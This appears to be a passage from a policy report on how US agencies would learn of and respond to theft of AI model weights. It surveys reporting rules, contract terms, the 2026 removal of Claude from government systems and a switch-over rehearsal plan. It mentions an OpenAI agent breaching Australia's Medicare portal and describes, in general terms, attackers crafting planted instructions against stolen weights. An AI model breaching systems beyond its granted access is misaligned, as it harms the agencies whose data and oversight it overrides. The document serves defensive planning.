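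Nuclear weapons research is another reasonable case. Much of the useful training data is too secret to give to a vendor, there are thousands of users, and the laboratories already have supercomputers, cleared staff and guarded sites. The laboratories could train a specialised model on weapons simulations while researchers kept using a commercial model for programming and general questions. They would have to keep the specialised model's weights as secret as its training data.

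Forces that may lose their connection have a weaker case for a model only the government holds. Defense One (2026) describes startups trying to build military AI that keeps working when an adversary cuts the link to the cloud. Any model stored on board a ship, including an open-weight one, can work without that link. Exclusive weights are worth paying for only if the ship's model also reads text that an adversary could write.

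A frontier-scale model for government alone might justify its cost for judging whether another country is preparing an attack, since that country writes or stages much of the evidence and a wrong answer could start a war. Even for this use, a government should first test whether two commercial models, a small exclusive screen and experienced analysts can do the job, because together they would cost far less than $1.85 billion a year.

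## Requiring vendors to report a suspected theft of weights

A government can respond to a theft of weights only if it knows about the theft, whether it buys a commercial model or commissions its own. The developer will often be the first to suspect a theft, because many copies of the weights are on its own machines. But most US reporting duties depend on what happened to government data, and a thief can copy a model without touching that data.

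### One theft to test the rules

Suppose a developer sells a model to civilian agencies through a FedRAMP-certified cloud service and a fine-tuned version to DoD. On day 1, its security staff discover that someone used a researcher's account to send a very large encrypted file out of the research cluster. They can't tell what was in it. On day 40, investigators confirm that the file contained the model's weights. The cluster held no government data, both government services are running normally, and nobody has been harmed.

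The agencies would want to hear about a suspected theft near day 1, because the thief could spend the next 39 days looking for wording that misleads the model. The table lists the rules that might require the developer to report it.

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's 2026 incident rules | An incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data | 15 minutes to one business day after evaluation | FedRAMP and affected agencies | Binding on new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026, and on existing ones from January 1, 2027, with grace periods |
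| Defense contract clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | A cyber incident that affects covered defense information, a system that holds it, or critical support to the military | 72 hours after discovery | DoD | In force |
| Proposed acquisition rule on controlled unclassified information | Improper disclosure, change or destruction of that information, or unauthorised access to a system that holds it | 72 hours after discovery | CISA or DoD, though industry reads the text differently | Proposed in June 2026 |
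| Proposed acquisition rule on cyber incidents | A security incident involving technology sold to the government | 8 hours, as proposed | CISA, as proposed | At the final-rule stage in September 2026 |
| Critical infrastructure reporting act (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | CISA | Rule under White House review since October 1, 2026 |
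| GSA's AI clause | Check the signed order | Check the order | Check the order | Effective October 19, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that causes death or injury, among other incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the urgent case | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
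| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's, after amendment | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days after the developer learns that its model is involved | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

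### Why FedRAMP's clock may never start

FedRAMP's old procedures gave a provider one hour to report any incident, suspected or confirmed, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). The duty covered even a "potential" loss of the cloud service's confidentiality. An agency could have argued that this included the day-1 transfer, because the missing file might be the model behind the service. But FedRAMP's definition of an incident covered only those affecting federal customer data, which weakened the argument. The argument might not have mattered much in practice, because most certified providers rarely reported any incident, according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, which attributes this to broad and often unclear rules.

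The 2026 rules replaced the single deadline with deadlines that depend on the service's certification class and the incident's severity. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* gives a provider 15 minutes to report a serious incident at Class D, one hour at Class C and six hours at Class B. A provider that doesn't rate the severity must treat the incident as the most serious kind. The first report should include the time of detection and the agencies likely to be affected.

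These deadlines are short, but they may not start until days after a provider detects an incident. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) explains that they start only once the provider has evaluated the incident and concluded that it must report it. Providers must evaluate incidents "promptly", but FedRAMP says that a provider that regularly waits days to do so has not broken the procedures, though its customers may reconsider using it.

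In the example, the developer would evaluate the transfer, find that the cluster held no federal data, and stop there. It would probably reach the same conclusion on day 40. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that certified providers must also file a quarterly report, either listing their reported incidents or attesting that they had none. The developer could truthfully attest that it had no reportable incidents while a thief was studying its model.

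An agency whose model reads letters from outsiders and can change records could reasonably argue that the theft is "likely to affect" the integrity of its data. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that only drafts text. In both cases, the developer decides whether the theft meets that standard.

The 2026 rules also ended the expectation that providers report to CISA. FedRAMP reasoned that a provider can't tell whether leaked files were sensitive or already public, so each agency should assess the damage and inform CISA itself. That makes sense for files, but after a theft of weights, the developer knows which version was stolen and which products share it. Each agency knows only how it uses its own product, so CISA would need the developer's report to see that one theft affects many agencies.

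### What the defense clause reaches

DoD's clause requires less proof. *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) defines a compromise to include a breach of security policy in which unauthorised copying "may have occurred". A contractor therefore can't wait until day 40 just because it lacks proof.

The clause applies to unclassified contractor systems that process, store or transmit covered defense information, so it does not cover the research cluster in the example, which does none of these. It could apply if the cluster also held the DoD edition. Covered defense information includes controlled technical information that a contractor develops for a contract, and the clause gives software code as an example of technical information. Weights that a developer fine-tuned for DoD might therefore qualify if the department restricts their distribution,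 but the public base model almost certainly would not.

DoD also leaves the clause out of contracts that are solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, which it buys in the same form as other customers do. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) kept the clause and this exemption in July, but suspended the next phase of the department's cybersecurity certification program. An office that buys an unmodified chatbot may therefore have no reporting clause in its contract.

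Where the clause applies, the contractor has two duties besides meeting the deadline. It must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after its report, and give DoD access to whatever it needs for a forensic investigation. Neither duty would start in the example, so if the developer normally deleted its network logs after 30 days, the best evidence of what left the cluster could be gone before day 40.

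### Three federal rules still pending

The proposed rule on controlled unclassified information would extend something like the defense clause to civilian contractors. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that the June version dropped the requirement to report "suspected" incidents and gave contractors 72 hours to report, instead of the eight in an earlier draft. The rule would not require a report in the example, because the cluster held no controlled unclassified information. Even if it had, a FedRAMP-certified provider that followed FedRAMP's procedures would not have to report separately.

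Wiley says vendors would report through one web portal at CISA for civilian contracts and one at DoD for defense contracts. But the Chamber of Commerce, quoted in Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026), thinks the rule's text still requires reports to separate contacts at each agency. If so, a developer with 24 agency customers might have to find 24 contacts after a theft. Procurement lawyers told Starks that the rule could be final by the end of 2026 but might take until the end of the president's term.

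The other acquisition rule could help more. According to Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program* (2026), the proposal required a first report within eight hours and updates every 72 hours, and it applied to off-the-shelf products. The 2023 text also covered incidents that "may have occurred" on systems used to develop a product for the government, which could include a research cluster. If the final rule keeps that wording, the developer would have to report on day 1. But the government has relaxed an eight-hour deadline in the companion rule, so an agency shouldn't count on a report that soon.

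The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the other rule that might apply even if no government data is involved. The 2024 proposal would cover any company that knowingly supplies information technology to the federal government, according to JD Supra, and would count a substantial loss of confidentiality on the company's own network as a reportable incident. Fox Rothschild's *CIRCIA Is Coming* (2026) points out that CISA can't change the 72-hour deadline because Congress wrote it into the act. CISA can still change the definitions. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted in October that the final text was not public when the rule went to the White House.

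The rule was still pending on November 10, and until it takes effect only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Companies can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from public disclosure. The developer in the example could make a voluntary report on day 1.

### State laws and the European code

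California's SB 53 mentions the theft of weights but requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". That threshold suits a law about catastrophic harm, but it gives no warning to an agency that wants to prepare before harm occurs.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, covering a theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The 72-hour reporting clock could start with a reasonable belief that such a theft had occurred. Later amendments brought the act's definitions close to California's and removed that earlier trigger.

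The EU code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself. Developers that signed the code's safety chapter agreed to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in such a breach. It is unclear whether suspecting a breach is enough to require a report. The code mentions suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", but this refers to suspecting that a model was linked to a breach, not that the breach took place. A cautious developer would report by day 6, while another might wait for confirmation and report by day 45.

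GSA's AI clause gives an agency rights to suspend a model and run tests, which would help it act on a warning of a suspected theft. But the clause may not guarantee that warning, so the agency still has to check whether its signed order requires the vendor to give one, and whether "incident" in that order includes events on the developer's research systems.

| Duty | After suspicion on day 1 | After confirmation on day 40 |
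|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's 2026 rules | Evaluate the incident, but probably report nothing | Probably still nothing |
| Defense clause | Nothing, unless the incident affected a covered system, in which case report by day 4 | The same |
| Proposed rule on controlled information | Nothing, even if it becomes final | Nothing |
| Proposed rule on cyber incidents | Report within 8 hours if the final text matches the proposal | Continue the updates |
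| CIRCIA, once in force | Report by day 4 if the suspicion already amounts to a reasonable belief | Report by day 43 at the latest, if the theft qualifies |
| GSA's AI clause | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing, unless the theft leads to death or injury |
| EU code, for signatories | Possibly report by day 6 | Report by day 45 |

If this theft had happened in early December 2026, only the European commitment in the table would clearly have required a report. The AI Office in Brussels could have known about the theft while the American agencies running the model did not.

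### Three months' silence over Medicare

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

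Nobody stole a model in this case, so it is only indirect evidence about theft. It is still worrying because the breach involved a government system, so officials had some chance of noticing the problem themselves and the company had an obvious party to warn. Neither would be true of a theft from a research cluster. A delay as long as the Australian one would also have lasted well past day 40.

The case shows that a reporting deadline alone is not enough. A deadline that runs from when a developer discovers an incident does not limit how long discovery takes. A contract also gives only the developer's customers a right to be told, but an AI agent can break into the system of a government agency that has never bought anything from the agent's developer.

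### The case for waiting

Companies have good reasons to want more time. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days to report, instead of 72 hours, in the rule on controlled information, arguing that the shorter deadline would be costly and difficult to meet. Contractors who report on the first day may be wrong, and agencies that receive too many false alarms will stop reading the reports.

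An agency can work out how many false alarms it should tolerate. Suppose that one suspicion in ten turns out to be a real theft, and that each notice costs an agency 20 hours of staff time. The agency then spends this much for each real theft it hears about:

20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 hours

Early notice is worthwhile if 39 extra days of preparation save the agency more than 200 hours of staff time per real theft. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that an agency can control how much work each notice triggers. If staff only have to keep their logs and check which systems run the named version, the first notice might take two hours to handle, or 20 hours per real theft if one suspicion in 10 is real. The total rises to 200 hours again if only one in 100 is real. A developer should therefore be able to send a warning early, and an agency should take only steps that need little staff time until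 there is more evidence.

A notice could also leak, and a thief who learns that the developer is investigating may destroy evidence or use the weights sooner. FedRAMP addressed a similar problem in its proposal by telling providers to leave out details that would help attackers. A first notice can omit how the intruder got in, because an agency only needs to know which version is affected to begin checking its systems. Telling two people at each agency is also safer than sending a general alert.

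The legal risk is harder to remove. Starks reports that the government has increasingly used the False Claims Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity. The act penalises companies that deceive the government for money, and a company may fear that an early report will become evidence against it. The pending rule on cyber incidents could add to this fear. Bidders would have to state that their past incident reports are current, accurate and complete, and a report filed on day 1 will probably contain mistakes. In November 2026 infrastructure associations asked Congress to renew the main cybersecurity information-sharing law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). That law protects companies that share information about threats, but sharing under it is voluntary.

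DoD's rules offer a partial solution. A contracting officer may not treat a report by itself as evidence that the contractor failed to protect its systems, and must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging compliance. The rules don't excuse a contractor whose security was inadequate, and they shouldn't, but they make reporting a suspicion no worse for the company than having the government discover the problem later.

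On balance, the case for early notice is stronger for weights than for most data. An agency told of a possible theft of weights can prepare before the thief has finished building an attack, whereas a company that loses a file of addresses can do little in the first few days for the people affected. The arguments for waiting mostly support keeping the first notice short and confidential, not delaying it.

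### A contract term that would start on day 1

An agency can fill much of the gap through its contract, though for a FedRAMP-certified service it may first have to establish a "demonstrable need". GSA could save agencies that trouble by adding a standard term to its AI clause. The wording below is a starting point for a contracting officer and a lawyer to adapt.

| Element | Suggested wording | Why it is there |
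|---|---|---|
| Threshold of suspicion | "The developer will give notice when it has reason to suspect that anyone has copied the weights of a covered model without permission. An unexplained transfer, or series of transfers, large enough to hold the weights is sufficient reason. So is a credible claim from outside." | The duty does not depend on proof or on government data |
| Clock | "The first notice is due 24 hours after any member of the developer's security staff forms that suspicion. Updates are due every 72 hours for two weeks and weekly after that, until the developer confirms or withdraws the notice." | A long evaluation can't delay the first notice |
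| Affected versions | "The notice will give the internal version name and file fingerprint, and list every government product built on the same base weights. It will also say whether the safeguards or system prompts may have been copied." | The agency can find its exposed systems, and learns whether the thief can practise against its filters too |
| Classified channel | "Each party will name two people with security clearances. Sensitive details will go only to them, over an approved classified system." | The developer can share evidence without alerting the thief |
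| Duty to help | "The developer will preserve relevant logs and system images for at least 180 days, give government investigators access to them, and help the agency test its edition against likely attacks." | Evidence survives a slow investigation, and the agency doesn't have to test the model alone |
| Protection for reporting | "A notice is not by itself evidence that the developer has broken this contract. A late notice is." | The developer has more to lose by waiting |

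The threshold for reporting will need the most negotiation. If it included every failed login, a large developer might send notices daily. If it required "credible evidence of exfiltration", the company's lawyers could spend weeks deciding what was credible. Listing a few observable events that require a report leaves less to argue about, and the parties can change the list after a year if most of the notices turn out to be false alarms.

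The 180 days are twice what the defense clause requires. In the example, a developer that reported on day 2 and kept its records for 90 days could delete them on day 92. That may be too soon if the thief studies the model for several months before the first planted letter appears.

A vendor should also obtain a DoD-approved digital certificate when it signs the contract, because contractors need one to file a report under the defense clause. A civilian agency without a classified network could name CISA as the recipient of its vendor's reports. CISA could then warn other agencies that run the same version, if someone keeps a list of them.

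The reporting term should also pass down to every company that holds a copy of the weights. If an agency buys a model through a reseller such as Palantir, the developer may have no contract with the agency, and if a thief copies the weights from a cloud company's servers, the developer may not notice. The defense clause sets a good example by having a subcontractor report directly to DoD and give the main contractor only the report's number, which saves time and keeps the details among fewer people.

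Under this term, the agency in the example would receive a short notice by day 2 naming the version that might have been stolen. It could keep its logs from that day and start checking what its systems read, but wait for better evidence before making the more expensive decision about replacing the model. It would get updates during the investigation and a confirmation on day 40. The term would not help if the developer never noticed the theft, so the agency should still test its systems as if someone might already have the weights.

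## Replacing a model that can no longer be trusted

Once an agency learns that someone has copied its model's weights, it has to keep answering letters and paying benefits while it looks for a safer option. The developer can't send a quick patch, as a software company would. The agency can restrict the current model, put checks around it, move to another vendor, or wait for the developer to train a successor.

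### Why a patch won't do

Once customers install a software patch, someone who stole the old code can't use that flaw against them. But a model has no single faulty line to correct. Training it to ignore one planted paragraph slightly changes many of its weights, which can alter its answers on unrelated tasks. Even then, a reworded version of the paragraph may still succeed.

In a March memorandum about Anthropic, Emil Michael warned of "drift", in which Claude could degrade as the company introduced new data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Claude models on DoD systems do not degrade or change on their own. To change one, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which DoD and the cloud companies test before DoD approves it. A developer can replace the model behind its own public service much faster because it controls the servers.

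The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version before delivering it. Judge Lin found nothing to support this. But a similar worry would be reasonable after a theft of model weights, because an intruder who could copy weights from a training cluster might also have tampered with the next model there. Before accepting a rushed replacement, an agency should ask for evidence that the intruder could read files but not change them.

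### The options, from fastest to slowest

The times in this table are planning estimates, based where possible on what agencies did in 2026.

| Response | Likely time | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the system reads and does | Hours to days | Keeps outsiders' text away from the model, or stops the model from acting on it | Staff have to do more by hand |
| Add outside checks | Days to weeks | A filter, a second model or a person looks for manipulated answers | The thief may find wording that passes, and reviewers get tired |
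| Switch vendor | Under two weeks for a simple chatbot, months for a system built around one model | The thief's copy no longer matches the agency's model | Some attacks carry over, and staff have to rework prompts |
| Wait for a successor | Probably months | New weights replace the stolen ones | A successor built on the same base may keep the same weaknesses |

An agency can start all four at once, and the quick measures matter most when the slow ones drag on. Suppose a thief is already attacking, limits stop three quarters of the attacks, and none of them work on the new vendor's model. The equivalent number of days at full exposure is:

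days before the limits + (days until the switch − days before the limits) × share of attacks that the limits miss

If the agency sets limits on day 2 and switches on day 220, its exposure is 2 + 218 × 0.25, or 56.5 days, compared with 220 without limits. An agency that could switch on day 14 would have only 14 days of exposure even without limits, and 5 with them.

Switching to a new vendor's model can also make things worse, because ordinary attacks may fool it more often than attacks refined on the stolen weights fool the old model. The original developer also has those weights, so it can prepare attacks on them and report how often they work. The agency can compare that rate with the results of its own tests of the substitute.

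The developer should run the same attacks against any successor. It should also say whether the successor comes from a new initial training run, because Chang and colleagues found that models from the same run failed on almost exactly the same prompts.

### What the removal of Claude showed about speed

The best available evidence on replacing a model comes from the US government's removal of Anthropic's models, which followed a contract dispute rather than a theft. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave DoD and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out.

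Many civilian agencies cut access within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. DHS leaders called for firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, agencies would have done this before they needed to turn a model off.

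Moving work to a new model took longer than blocking the old one. The State Department needed less than two weeks to put a different model behind StateChat, but DoD had built far more on Claude. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited two people who said that Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. Switching models means rewriting and retesting these, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

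On March 5 DoD's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) dates the order to March 6.) Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

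Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". Taken with Stanley's estimate, this suggests that Maven switched between mid-April and roughly mid-July. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* had already reported a figure of 90% on August 26, but for Anthropic's products rather than classified work. If the two figures measure the same thing, little of the remaining 10% moved in the two weeks between them.

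According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the statement that DoD no longer used Claude came on October 5. That was 220 days after the president's order and about five weeks after the department's own deadline. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

### What it cost, and what users lost

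The court's account of the facts describes some of the effects on contractors but gives no figure for what the government spent. One Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said that some members would have to re-engineer products to keep their DoD contracts. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

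There is less evidence about how the change affected users. StateChat's users got an older model than the one they lost, while Maven's users preferred ChatGPT, according to Michael. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS the change had not hampered operations. Both men may be right, but Michael helped bring about the change and Sankar's company had to carry it out, so an agency planning its own switch should want measurements of errors and delays.

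A switch after a theft could be easier or harder than this one. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another vendor, and a developer that had just lost its weights would probably be at least as willing. If the theft affected only one version, an agency could also stay with the same vendor. But DoD could safely keep running Claude for seven months because nobody was known to be using stolen weights against the department. And if a theft exposed many agencies at once, they would all need the same substitutes, testers and contractors in the same weeks.

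Some agencies may also lack the hardware to run a substitute. In May, the CIA and the National Security Agency lacked the hardware to run the newest ChatGPT.

### Two rulings under two laws

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each in a different court.

The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law for national security systems. The law defines the risk as "an adversary" sabotaging or otherwise subverting such a system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before the government acted, and that DoD had skipped steps the law requires. She ruled for the government on the claim that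 the president had exceeded his powers. Her ruling does not require DoD to buy from Anthropic.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that the decision gives too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer's view is that a military that depends on a model can't let the vendor keep controlling its lawful uses.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a similar argument on September 25 in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. The judges voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from DoD's supply chain. CCIA, a technology industry association critical of the ruling, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority looked at what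 Anthropic does and read "manipulate" to require no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the act for deceptive, subversive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would make any contractor a risk if it enforces restrictions DoD considers unreasonable.

The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), so the two courts disagree about more than the wording of two statutes. The appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, while Lin found that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model. These views of the technology conflict less than they may appear to, since a model's training can still lead it to refuse a request even if nobody can switch it off remotely.

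For now, DoD can exclude Anthropic, but the government cannot enforce the president's ban on its use by civilian agencies. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

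An agency responding to a theft shouldn't need either statute, because it can suspend the model under its contract without accusing the developer of anything. A temporary suspension also seems legally safer than a permanent ban. Lin ruled against eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. Lin ruled in favour of five others, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the evidence didn't show that they had made a final decision.

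If officials later want to exclude a vendor under § 3252, they must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin saw no sign that DoD had considered any such measures. An agency that has tried limits and outside checks, and recorded how they worked, could cite those records in its written finding.

### Nineteen days without Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's customers had a different kind of interruption when the company withdrew its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on June 12, 2026, because of new export controls. It restored them on July 1.

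The effect on a government user would have depended on where the model ran. An agency that used one of these models through Anthropic's own service would have lost it for 19 days. A copy already installed on a government network did not need that service, so it could have kept working. It is unclear how many government users were in each position.

If an agency could change models as quickly as the State Department did with StateChat, it would have had a substitute for the last week or so of the nineteen days the original model was unavailable. A system like Maven would still have been in the early stages of a switch when the original came back. An agency that relies on such a system needs a way to do the essential work without any model, because a substitute that isn't already installed will arrive too late.

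### A rehearsal plan

An agency can find out how long a switch would take by practising one. The exercise below is for an agency that uses a commercial model to summarise suppliers' letters and update their records. It starts with a mock vendor notice that identifies a stolen version of the model. The suggested two-week target matches StateChat, and the suggested 60-day target assumes that the agency has already installed and tested a standby.

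| Time after notice | Who acts | Task | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Security officer on duty | Keep every prompt and answer from now on | The system has been deleting them |
| 4 hours | Keeper of the agency's model map | List every system that runs the named version, including contractors' products | Another system turns up later |
| 24 hours | Official responsible for each system | Stop the model from changing records, and send letters from unknown suppliers to staff | Only the vendor can change the settings |
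| 3 days | Security testers | Send in letters with planted instructions, and see whether the new checks catch them | A false summary reaches an official unnoticed |
| 5 days | Authorising official and contracting officer | Approve the substitute for this work, and confirm that the contract covers enough use | Nobody present has the authority to sign |
| 14 days | Technical team | Move the summaries to the substitute | Staff can't keep up with its mistakes |
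| 60 days | Technical team and contractors | Move the work of updating records, with rewritten prompts | The old model is still running because one workflow depends on it |

One person should lead the exercise and have the power to restrict a system without waiting for a committee. Someone from outside the team should time the exercise and record what went wrong, because the people who run a system have an interest in reporting that the switch went well.

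The agency needs to test the substitute before the exercise, on the hardware it would run on in practice. A useful test set is 200 old letters for which staff have agreed the correct summaries. If the current model gets 190 right and the substitute gets 180, accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and the number of mistakes doubles. An agency that receives 5,000 letters a week would then have about 500 wrong summaries to find and correct instead of 250. The agency should decide beforehand how many wrong summaries it can handle each week. It should also check that attacks prepared on the current model mostly fail on the substitute.

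The agency should also test its map of systems live. At a quiet time, the technical team can block the agency's connections to the model for an hour, much as DHS proposed to do with its firewall, and see what stops working. Anything that fails but isn't on the map is a dependence the agency didn't know it had. This test won't find models installed on the agency's own machines or running inside a contractor's cloud, so the team has to ask about those separately.

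If eight people spend two days on each rehearsal, two rehearsals a year take 32 working days. That is reasonable for a system that pays benefits, but excessive for a chatbot that helps staff write emails, which probably needs only an annual check that its substitute still works. A critical system needs another rehearsal whenever its main model or its standby changes.

The team should also practise switching back to the old model. Some notices will turn out to be false alarms, and an agency that can switch back within a day will be more willing to act on the next notice.
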